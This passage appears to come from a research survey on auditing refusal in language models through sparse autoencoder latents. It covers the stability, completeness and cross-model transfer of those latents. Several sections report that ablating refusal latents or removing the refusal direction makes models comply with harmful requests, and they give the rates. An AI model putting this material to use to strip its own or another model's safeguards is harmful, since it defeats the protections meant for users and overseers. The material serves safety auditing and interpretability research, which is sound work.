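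Other interactions have the opposite effect. When Kendiukhov ablated pairs of related latents, their joint effect averaged 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and for triplets it was about 59%. He calls this redundancy, but if the latents were backups for each other, their joint effect would have been larger than the sum, which happened in only 0.14% of cases. The latents he tested evidently act on the same things, so testing them one at a time would find them all but exaggerate their combined importance. An auditor of refusal has to allow for both backups and this kind of overlap.

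### Shortcuts

The standard shortcut is to rank all latents by attribution and run exact tests only on the top of the list. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) developed this method for neurons and attention heads. They counted 2.7 billion neuron activations when a 70-billion-parameter model reads 1,024 tokens, too many to test separately. They also fixed two common causes of missed components: attention so focused that its gradient is almost zero, and direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. To estimate what the ranking still misses, they ablated random subsets of the untested components. This would suit an audit of refusal, because a large effect from a random subset would show that the ranking had missed something, although it wouldn't identify the latents responsible.

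A few exact tests can also correct the estimates for untested components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that attribution errors on one prompt tend to have the same sign. They measured the error on a small sample of neurons and subtracted the median error from the other estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with using the same computation to test the neurons with the largest estimates. The method also helped in a 32-billion-parameter model. But it estimates only the separate effect of each component, so it would miss backup components.

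To find combinations, an auditor has to choose latents jointly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) does this by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for every latent, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It trains the weights to reproduce the output of a linear probe, so the chosen latents account for the probe's output but may have little influence on the model's answer. Training the weights on refusal itself would avoid this, but each training step would need a forward and a backward pass through the model.

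Another approach relies on interactions being rare. *SPEX* (2025) hides many combinations of inputs from a model and uses a method from signal processing to find the few interactions that explain the results. For $n$ inputs and $s$ important interactions of at most $k$ inputs each, the computation grows roughly with $s \times k \times n$, while an exhaustive search grows with $n^k$. The method can handle about 1,000 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and Kang (2025) use decision trees in *ProxySPEX* to do the same with a tenth of the model runs. When they applied it to attention heads, they could remove more heads without harming the model's answers than with methods that score each head separately. This method could search a shortlist of a few hundred latents, but not a whole dictionary.

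Prakash and colleagues propose matching pursuit, which builds a set by repeatedly adding the element that improves it most. If they choose each latent by ablation, each addition from a pool of 2,800 would need almost 2,800 runs. The method could also fail at the first step if refusal has perfect backups, because ablating any single latent would then have no effect.

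## Checking that the result is repeatable and complete

A search for refusal latents produces a list from one dictionary, which depends on its random initialization, its width and the text it was trained on. Before accepting the list, an auditor should check how much of it would remain if these were different, and how much of the refusal mechanism it leaves out.

### Retraining with another seed

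SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Ideally, two runs with different seeds would find the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the latents of two SAEs to maximize average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two with 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, a small research model, shared 42%.

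Training more SAEs recovers the missing latents only slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, but wider dictionaries and more active latents per token reduced it. Some of the unmatched latents were readable. One had a label about common words in legal and licensing text that scored 0.91 for detection. Any single dictionary therefore probably lacks some readable latents that another run would find.

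Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often referred to fragments of words. Switching off stable latents damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. More training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

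Gerasimov and colleagues think that many latents are unstable because the same space can be divided up in different ways. If many features lie in one plane, different sets of directions can describe that plane about equally well, and each run finds a different set. In a toy model with 80 ordinary features and 20 in a shared plane, SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The unstable latents in GPT-2 also spanned much the same subspace in every run, although this doesn't prove that they all have this cause.

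An unstable latent can still give a valid ablation result, because subtracting its vector can lower the model's refusals whether or not another SAE would have found that vector. But the auditor can't treat the latent as a natural unit of the model. It is therefore better to repeat the whole search in each retrained dictionary, then check whether the resulting sets of latents span similar subspaces and whether ablating them stops the same refusals.

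Each repeat needs the full amount of training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens of Gemma-2-2B's activations with one trained on 500 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly as good, but only 2% of the latents closely matched those of the SAE trained on 500 million. With 50 million tokens, only 29% did.

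By the earlier estimates, training five SAEs on one layer of Qwen3.5-27B would take about 27 GPU-hours, 19 of them for running the model once. For Llama 3.3 70B, the total would be about 70 GPU-hours. The true figures are probably several times higher, but a team that can train one dictionary can usually train a few more. Public dictionaries are less useful for this check. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all SAEs in the first Gemma Scope collection, which Joad and colleagues used, started from the same seed.

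### When the most important latents are the least stable

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the latents with the largest effects were less reproducible than others in seven of ten models, including Llama-3.1-70B. The study ranked latents by how much ablating each one worsened next-token prediction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

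This happens because a few tokens have oversized activations, which make most of the variation lie along one direction. Suppose an SAE has to rebuild the activation (16, 0). It can use one latent with direction (1, 0) and strength 16, or two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 10. Both solutions are exact. But ablating either latent in the pair leaves (8, 6) or (8, −6), which has a large second component that the original activation lacked. The ablated latent therefore looks very important, although another run might have used a different pair.

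The older type of SAE penalises the sum of the strengths, so its training favours the single latent, for which the sum is 16 rather than 20. Its top 50 latents recurred at rates of 95–100%. Many newer SAEs, including those in Qwen-Scope, limit the number of active latents instead of penalising their strengths, so their training favours neither solution.

The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, 4–39.5% of the top 50 latents recurred without this change and 73–99.5% recurred with it. An auditor whose SAE is already trained can get a similar result by dropping the latents that point partly along the dominant direction. These made up at most 4% of the active dictionary.

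Researchers have tested this remedy on a model with 70 billion parameters, but not on refusal. In the behavioural test, which used subject–verb agreement, five latents from the corrected ranking were enough to switch the model between "is" and "are" in 9% of cases in GPT-2, 32% in Pythia-1.4B and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B, up from zero in all three. The remedy also does not solve most of the seed problem, because the share of latents that recurred across whole dictionaries remained between 44% and 68%. The top latents in both Gemma models were already stable, so audits of Llama and Qwen models need this check more.

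An auditor with only one dictionary can try to predict which latents would recur in another training run. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs on Pythia-70M and fitted a classifier to six statistics from a single run. The classifier ranked a stable latent above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for activation frequency alone. The best single statistic, at 82%, was a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Latents in crowded regions were more stable, which surprised the team. This may be because those regions contain concepts that every run has to learn.

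The classifier also worked on Pythia-410M and, after rescaling, fairly well on GPT-2. Lim and colleagues did not test larger models or study refusal. Stability depended heavily on sparsity. The share of stable latents was 64% when 64 were active per token but only 3.4% when 256 were, partly because most of the latents in that second dictionary were never active.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, change the training itself. Suppose a latent with encoder direction $e$ and decoder direction $d$ has to rebuild the activation $s\,d$ alone. Without an offset, its strength must be

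$$e \cdot (s\,d) = s, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e \cdot d = 1.$$

Standard training leaves this product near zero for many latents, and those latents tend to be hard to interpret. Brzozowski and Chung force it to equal one for every latent. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, this constraint made dictionaries trained from different seeds more alike, improved reconstruction, and left almost no latents permanently inactive. They do not test refusal, and they leave larger models to future work.

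Some of their evidence that the latents are also more useful comes from the spurious correlation removal benchmark. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin concluded that this benchmark should not be used to evaluate SAEs. However, the stability results don't depend on it.

### Comparing with a random dictionary

Readable latents can come from a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on ordinary Pythia models with SAEs trained on versions with random weights. In many settings, the two sets of SAEs had similar scores for interpretability and reconstruction.

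In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the language model intact and made parts of the SAE random. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows the results for one type of SAE on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well the single best latent detects a concept such as sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Editing measures whether an intervention can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others.

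| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random decoder | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen versions match trained SAEs and that the usual measures aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

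"Match" overstates these results, because across two models and several types of SAE, the trained version was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The soft-frozen SAE, which did best on editing, is also far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any direction that training favours. By comparison, the similarity between Yeo and colleagues' refusal latents and the refusal direction is only 0.23. The probing results are still a warning, because for most simple concepts, at least one of 73,728 random directions will detect the concept fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on SAEs.

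Checking whether latents recur across training seeds can reveal problems that these label scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many labels still scored well, but hardly any latents recurred across seeds. A dictionary with fixed random directions would also fail this check, because two random sets of directions in a high-dimensional space almost never contain close matches.

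The obvious control for refusal is to repeat the search with a frozen dictionary of the same width. If the frozen dictionary's latents stop as many refusals with as few side effects, training the dictionary added nothing to the causal result. This is a stricter test than ablating random latents from the trained dictionary, because the search selects the best of the random directions. Korznikov and colleagues did not test refusal, but each of their SAEs took only about 12 hours to train on one GPU, so the control is practical for small models.

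### Changing the width

A latent in a narrow dictionary often splits into several more specific latents in a wider one. For example, one latent for base64 text (data encoded as characters) became separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text. If width only changed the level of detail, an auditor could choose whichever level was convenient.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found that an SAE's width affects which information its latents capture. They inserted latents from wider SAEs into narrower ones, mostly on GPT-2. Some latents improved the reconstruction by adding information the narrower SAE had missed. Others worsened it by duplicating information already there.

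Wider SAEs also combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, needs two of them to represent a blue square. If the dictionary has nine latents, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one. Sparsity therefore favours the nine combinations over the six simpler concepts. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

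They conclude that widening a dictionary is unlikely to produce a unique and complete set of indivisible units, and they recommend trying several widths to see which suits the task. The number of latents involved in refusal can therefore depend on the dictionary's width. A narrow dictionary might have one latent for weapons and one for refusing, while a wide one might have separate latents for refusing requests about weapons and refusing requests about drugs.

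Combined latents can also cause absorption, in which a general latent is inactive where a more specific one is active. For instance, a latent for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. The same could happen with refusal. Suppose refusal and weapons are two directions at right angles, and a request about weapons has a strength of 1 along both. Two separate latents reconstruct this with strengths that add up to 2. A single latent halfway between the directions does it with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, and so has a smaller sparsity penalty. With this combined latent, the general refusal latent would be inactive on requests about weapons. If an auditor ablated the general latent, the model would still refuse those requests, and the auditor might wrongly infer a separate refusal mechanism.

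More training data doesn't reliably prevent this. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million tokens. Repeating the search at another width is a more useful check. The public dictionaries for Gemma 3 come in two widths at every layer, so an auditor can do this without training anything.

### Measuring the reconstruction error

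An SAE's reconstruction error may hold part of the refusal mechanism. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length, so the error is far from random noise. Larger SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same contexts badly as smaller ones did, so an auditor can't count on a larger SAE to fix poor reconstruction on a particular kind of request.

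The usual measure, explained variance, can hide a large error. If one direction carries a share $w$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share elsewhere} \approx \frac{\text{reported unexplained share}}{1-w}.$$

In *Massive Activations*, an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. For Gemma Scope 2, a public dictionary, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was typically about twice the reported figure. For Qwen-Scope, also public, it was about 99 times the reported figure, but the difference almost disappeared when the researchers excluded tokens with extreme activations, as the Qwen team had done in training.

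An auditor of refusal should also measure the error along the refusal direction. For the Gemma dictionaries that Yeo and colleagues used, the cosine similarity of 0.86 means that 1 − 0.86², or 26%, of the direction's squared length was missing. Further training on conversations reduced this to 4%.

To see whether the autoencoder's reconstruction error affects refusals, the auditor can ablate the listed latents twice, once with the error added back and once without it. If refusals persist only when the error is added back, the error probably carries part of the refusal mechanism. Dropping the error also damages the model in general, so the auditor should compare the result with the effect of removing a random vector of the same length.

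### A shared core and a long tail

Joad and colleagues provide the best evidence on how many latents refusal involves. They used dictionaries with 16,384 latents at three of the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. For each of 11 request categories, they listed the 1,000 latents with the highest refusal scores. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Layer | On at least one list | On all 11 lists | On some lists but not all |
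|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,401 | 591 | 810 |
| 20 | 1,435 | 517 | 918 |
| 31 | 1,579 | 421 | 1,158 |

The overlap is much larger than expected by chance. If each list at layer 9 were a random 1,000 of the 1,401 latents, only about 34 would be on all 11 lists. The most widely shared latents had labels about harmful requests, prohibited content and disinformation. More specialised ones had labels about mocking harassment, audio transcription or requests for visual art. Some shared latents had labels about harm when the examples came from one dataset and about the model's abilities when the examples came from another, so the label partly depended on the choice of examples.

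The shared core helps explain why different refusal directions have similar effects. Joad and colleagues found that steering the model along the average decoder direction of a category's top latents had much the same effect as steering along the refusal directions themselves. Steering with random latents had a much weaker and less consistent effect. The active refusal latents also reconstructed each category's refusal direction well, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97.

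The size of the core is much less certain than its existence. The interventions used only a few top latents per category, so most of the several hundred latents in the core have not been tested causally. The count also depends on the cutoff of 1,000 and comes from only one dictionary per layer. Joad and colleagues describe the division into a core and a long tail as a hypothesis.

A list of refusal latents may be complete only for the kinds of requests the auditor tried. At layer 31, any one category supplies 1,000 latents, and the other ten add 579. An auditor could add categories one at a time and count the new latents each brings. If the last few categories still add many, the list is unfinished. If they add none, the list may be nearly complete for similar requests, but a very different kind of request could still involve new latents.

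The other checks are also hardest to pass in the tail. Rare latents are less likely to recur when the dictionary is retrained with another seed, and splitting and absorption both produce specialised latents. Some of the tail may therefore reflect how one dictionary divides up refusal, and another might divide it differently.

A list of refusal features may also be harder to complete for some models than for others. In one test, Gemma and Llama-3.1-8B both originally refused half of the harmful requests. Removing a safety direction lowered the rate to 11% in Gemma but only to 38% in Llama. Joad and colleagues suspect that Llama has redundant paths to refusal.

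### How a search misses rare latents

The formula for the chance of missing a rare feature in a sample of text, $(1-p)^U$, also applies to requests. Suppose a latent makes the model refuse requests on one narrow subject, a share $p$ of harmful requests activate it, and the auditor draws $U$ requests independently. The table gives the chance that none of them activates the latent for three values of $U$: 32, the number of requests per class that Joad and colleagues used to estimate a refusal direction; 861, the number that Prakash and colleagues searched; and 10,000.

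| Latent active on | 32 requests | 861 requests | 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request in 100 | 72% | 0.02% | below 0.01% |
| 1 request in 1,000 | 97% | 42% | below 0.01% |
| 1 request in 100,000 | 99.97% | 99% | 90% |

If the tail contained 500 latents that were each active on one request in 1,000, a search with 861 requests would miss about 211 of them. To have a 95% chance of activating a given latent at least once, the auditor needs about $3/p$ requests, where $p$ is the fraction of requests on which the latent is active. For these latents, that is about 3,000 requests.

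Even that is optimistic, because activating a latent once isn't enough to put it on the shortlist. A latent that is active on one of 32 harmful requests and no harmless ones has an activation difference of only 0.03, far below that of a latent active on half of the harmful requests. Choosing requests on purpose helps when the auditor can guess the subject, which isn't possible with a hidden trigger.

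The dictionary may also lack the latent altogether. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies ranged from about one example in 16 to one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real model, but the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the rare features.

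### Which conclusions survive

A claim that refusal latents are present can pass these checks if the latents, or at least the subspace they span, reappear with other seeds and there is evidence beyond the label. The core that Joad and colleagues found is a good candidate, but it still needs testing with retrained dictionaries.

Causal claims can also hold even when dictionaries differ, as long as they are about measured effects. An auditor might report that ablating the refusal latents from each of five dictionaries reduced refusals of new requests much more than ablating latents from a frozen random dictionary did. This would remain true even if the five dictionaries divided the mechanism differently. It would not show that any one latent is a basic part of the model, or that its label describes what it does.

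An auditor can report completeness only as a percentage for a stated set of requests, such as the share of refusals that stop when the auditor ablates every latent on the list. The remaining refusals may come from the reconstruction error, from backup latents or from the tail. The percentage is weak evidence about categories the auditor didn't test.

The search can't show that a dangerous mechanism is absent, because both the dictionary and the test requests can miss something rare. Repeating the search with five seeds adds less evidence than it seems to, because all five dictionaries are trained on the same text and tested on the same requests, so they are likely to miss the same rare things.

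## Whether findings carry over to other model sizes and families

A list of refusal latents that passes all of these checks still describes only one model, usually one much smaller than the most widely used models. If findings carry over between models, an auditor could run the compute-intensive search on a small model and only confirm the result on the large one. Otherwise, every new model needs its own dictionary, search and checks.

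### Four grades of carrying over

A finding can carry over in four ways, which need different evidence.

| Grade | What has to match | How to measure it | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Both models have a latent with the same description | Compare labels and top-activating texts | The two latents may have different effects |
| Geometry | The latents have a similar arrangement in both models | Compare the latent spaces, or fit a map between them | The arrangement may have no influence on the answers |
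| Effect | Changing the matching latents changes refusal by a similar amount | Repeat the intervention, with random controls | The effect may differ on other requests |
| Procedure | The same search finds the latents at a similar cost | Run the search unchanged on both models | The search may fail only because one dictionary is poor |

An auditor who wants to skip the search on the large model needs refusal latents to have the same effects in both models, while someone who only wants to estimate the audit's cost needs the same search procedure to work on both. Neither condition guarantees the other, since the same search could find refusal latents in two models that work quite differently.

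Matching labels are the weakest evidence that a finding carries over to another model. Goel and colleagues compared two latents for "green" in the same model that had similar top-activating texts but different effects. Labels also depend on how a dictionary divides up a concept. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* lists four latents that contribute to the refusal direction in Qwen3-1.7B, one each for the opening of a refusal, apology, formal language and hedging. An auditor who searched another model's labels for "refusal" might find a counterpart to one of these and miss the other three.

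### Matching latents by their activity

Researchers usually match latents by running two models on the same text and pairing each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activity correlates most closely with its own. The method compares activity token by token, so the models need the same tokenizer, which rules out most comparisons between families.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired latents in this way and compared the geometry of the paired sets. They used two measures that ignore rotation, since the same arrangement may have different orientations in two models. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of each set and searches for linear combinations of them that correlate across the two sets. Representational similarity analysis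 (RSA) measures the distance between every two latents within each model and tests whether latents close together in one model are also close together in the other.

The SVCCA score between middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. SVCCA is a looser test because it can stretch and combine directions to improve the fit, so the two scores suggest that the models' sets of latents span similar spaces but differ in their details.

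These scores cover only a selected minority of latents. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that shared no keyword among their top-activating tokens, and pairs in which several latents had the same partner. They also dropped latents that were most active on padding, spaces, line breaks or punctuation. This left only 10–30% of the pairs. When they compared the chat version of Llama 3 8B with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same architecture, they kept 7% of the pairs and the SVCCA score was 0.3.

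Refusal latents would probably do badly in this procedure. Of the 110 latents that Prakash and colleagues listed for Llama, 22 had labels about punctuation, so the filter might have removed them. Lan and colleagues also matched the Gemma latents on only 22,500 tokens of web text, where a latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active about twice. They found strong matches for groups of latents about particular subjects, with an SVCCA score of 0.83 for emotions between two small Pythia models and 0.60 between two generations of Gemma. But the six subjects in their main results did not include harm or refusal.

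The choice of text can also make different latents look alike. Suppose model A has a latent for refusing violent requests and model B has a latent for violence in general. In a sample of 100,000 web passages, A's latent is active on 10 and B's on 1,000, including the same 10. If we treat each latent as on or off, their correlation is about 0.1. If the auditor instead uses 500 violent requests and 500 harmless ones, both latents are active on all the violent requests and none of the harmless ones, so the correlation is 1. The auditor would need violent text that isn't a request, as well as requests of both kinds, to tell the two latents apart.

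### Shared dictionaries and linear maps

Two models can also share one dictionary, if a researcher trains a crosscoder on the activations of both. The public crosscoders that McDougall and colleagues trained each combine layers of a single model, so an auditor can't use them to compare sizes. In a crosscoder for models A and B, one list of strengths $c$ has to rebuild both activations:

$$\hat{x}_A = \sum_i c_i f_i^A, \qquad \hat{x}_B = \sum_i c_i f_i^B.$$

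If $f_i^B$ is close to zero, latent $i$ belongs to model A only. Using a crosscoder avoids matching two dictionaries after training, but its sparsity penalty favours shared latents. If A has a refusal latent and B has a harm latent that are active on the same requests, the crosscoder may merge them because one shared latent incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones.

A linear map makes it possible to move a dictionary from one model to another. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained a pair of maps between the residual streams of a small and a large model from the same family. If $P_\downarrow$ takes activations from the large model to the small one and $P_\uparrow$ takes them back, an SAE with encoder $W_e$ and decoder $W_d$ becomes an SAE for the large model:

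$$W_e' = P_\downarrow W_e, \qquad W_d' = W_d P_\uparrow.$$

The dictionary moved from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B was much better than a random one but left 21–42% of the variance in the larger model unexplained. This is partly because Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B has 3,584, so the moved dictionary can't describe anything in the remaining 1,280 dimensions. Failing to find a mechanism with this dictionary is therefore very weak evidence that the larger model lacks it.

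The moved dictionary was more useful as a starting point for training. With two Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, starting from it took 30–50% less computation than training from scratch to reach about 90% explained variance.

Some latents transferred much better than others. In a pair of GPT-2 models, latents for the structure of a text transferred fairly consistently, while latents for its subject tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Transferred directions for making Gemma answer in a particular language worked almost fully for some languages and hardly at all for others. An average over many latents is therefore a poor guide to how well any one refusal latent will transfer. Chen, Merullo and colleagues fitted their maps only on general web text and left chat-formatted text to future work.

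### Refusal directions at up to 72 billion parameters

The best evidence that a refusal mechanism carries over to large models concerns directions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, studied 11 chat models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a refusal direction in one model, mapped it into another, and added it there to see whether the second model refused harmless requests. They compared the result with the effect of the second model's own direction:

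$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}.$$

Here $E_0$ is the refusal rate without intervention. If a model's own direction raised refusals from 0% to 80% and the carried direction raised them to 40%, the recovery $R$ would be 50%.

When the team fitted the map on 5,400 ordinary questions, recovery averaged 54% over 100 pairs of models. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests to the fitting data raised the average to 102%. Random directions recovered at most 1%. With the requests included, recovery was the same within model families as between them and did not depend on the difference in size. A direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in Llama-3.1-70B, and one from the 70B model recovered 96% in the 1B model.

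The difference between 54% and 102% shows how much the text matters. Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score $c$, which is 1 if the map's training text varies strongly along the direction being moved and 0 if it doesn't vary along it at all. If the two models correspond linearly, the angle $\theta$ between the carried direction and the native one satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

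where $\kappa$ depends on the pair of models and is at least 1. Ordinary questions gave an average coverage of 0.88, so even with $\kappa = 1$ the angle could be as large as 28 degrees. With requests included, coverage was 0.995 and the limit was 6 degrees. A map fitted only on school maths problems recovered 2%. Universality studies that match latents on web text may therefore underestimate how well refusal carries over.

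This result is evidence that the models have corresponding mechanisms, but it saves an auditor little work. The target model's own direction, computed from the same 32 requests, recovered 97%, so an auditor doesn't need to import one from another model.

Armstrong and colleagues say they did not test SAE latents, and a match in the refusal direction between models implies little about them. The refusal latents that Yeo and colleagues found had a cosine similarity of 0.23 with the refusal direction, so only about 5% of a latent's squared length lies along it. Two models could therefore have the same refusal direction but very different latents contributing to it.

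The team also had to adjust the procedure between models. They added the direction halfway through each model, but in Qwen2.5-72B this had no effect at any strength, so they had to use a later layer. The strength needed to make models refuse half of the harmless requests varied eightfold between models. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful requests to begin with, so the team could not use it as a target for refusal. The two largest models ran in 4-bit precision, which saves memory by rounding the weights.

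*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that the causal role of the refusal direction differs between model families in agents that can act on a request by calling a tool. Removing the direction lowered refusal of harmful requests in Command-R, and to a lesser degree in Mistral and Llama, but raised it in Qwen and Gemma. Adding it made Qwen and Llama refuse harmless requests but had no effect in Mistral or Gemma. Yet in every model, low activity along the direction predicted an unsafe tool call, with a random unsafe case showing lower activity than a random safe one 76–86% of the time.

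These findings conflict with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who lowered refusal in both Qwen and Gemma by removing each model's own direction. The studies may have used different versions of the models or computed the direction at different places. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret because the strength and layer needed vary widely between models. An auditor who gets no effect in a new family should vary the procedure before concluding that the mechanism is different.

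Relations between kinds of refusal may carry over to other models more reliably than individual effects. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained classifiers on the activations of several models. Classifiers trained on safety refusals recognised refusals due to missing knowledge with 80–86% accuracy, while those trained on knowledge refusals recognised safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. The gap was 22 to 27 percentage points in every model.

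### Safety latents in different families

Most comparisons of the latents themselves have involved models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) looked for safety latents at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They translated 7,745 questions about technology, many only indirectly harmful, into seven other languages. For each language and layer, they selected the five latents that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one, which could be a refusal.

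The latents for harmful answers and those for harmless answers were both most informative in the last third of the layers for all eight languages in Qwen and Gemma, and for five of the eight in Llama. The latents for harmful answers peaked earlier in five languages in Llama and six in Qwen, while the latents for harmless answers peaked earlier in five in Gemma. Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that the order is specific to each model. But the order may be noise, because a coin tossed eight times gives at least five heads 36% of the time, and the languages are not independent, since the questions are translations of each other.

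Model families differed in how similar the directions of safety latents were to those of latents for the language of the request. In Llama and Qwen, the similarity was greatest in the late layers, where the safety latents were most informative. In Gemma, the two kinds of latents remained largely separate. The difference matters in practice because changing safety latents sometimes also changed the language of the answer.

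Gemma was the exception in both comparisons, but it was also the only model with a different type of SAE. Upadhyaya and Sikdar trained the SAEs for Llama and Qwen themselves, using a type that fixes the average number of active latents. For Gemma they used public SAEs, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. Either the model or the SAE type could explain the difference. Training the type used for Llama and Qwen on a few Gemma layers would help show which one does.

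Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) tested larger models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, though they were detecting unsafe requests rather than studying refusal. Their detectors learn only from safe requests, which they group by SAE latents, and flag a new request that doesn't fit the nearest group. One version measures the request's distance from the group's centre using only the most frequently active latents. The other adapts the SAE to each group and measures how badly it reconstructs the request. The table gives the chance of ranking an unsafe request above a safe one, both for each detector and for a linear probe trained on labelled examples of safe and unsafe requests.

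| Model | Distance | Reconstruction | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |

The method works in all five larger models, which is encouraging for the procedure grade. Its results show no clear trend with size above 8 billion parameters. Chen, Kur and colleagues attribute the poor result for the smallest model to the quality of its representations, but the linear probe scored 0.982 on that model, so its activations contain the necessary information. The latents or the detectors evidently failed to extract it. The smallest model is also from an older generation, so its size may not be the reason for the poor result.

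Some audits compare behaviour across many models but examine mechanisms in only one family. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) tested refusals of biosecurity requests in five architectures but analysed latents only in two small Gemma models, and it names Llama and Qwen as the priority for replication. It calibrated and evaluated its main measure on the same 75 prompts. On new prompts with a different framing, the measure ranked the levels of risk in the opposite order. Findings that fail on new prompts to the same model are unlikely to hold for other models.

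### Refusal latents in Gemma models of three sizes

Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) come closest to testing the effect of model size in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* They ablated the latents most similar to the refusal direction in three sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama-3.1-8B, on requests that the models normally refused. They counted an answer as harmful compliance only if it was coherent and the Llama Guard classifier labeled it unsafe. In three of the models, they also used HarmBench's classifier, which checks whether the answer does what the request asked. The table shows the results of ablating the same number of latents in each model.

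| Model | Harmful compliance, Llama Guard | Harmful compliance, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | not reported |
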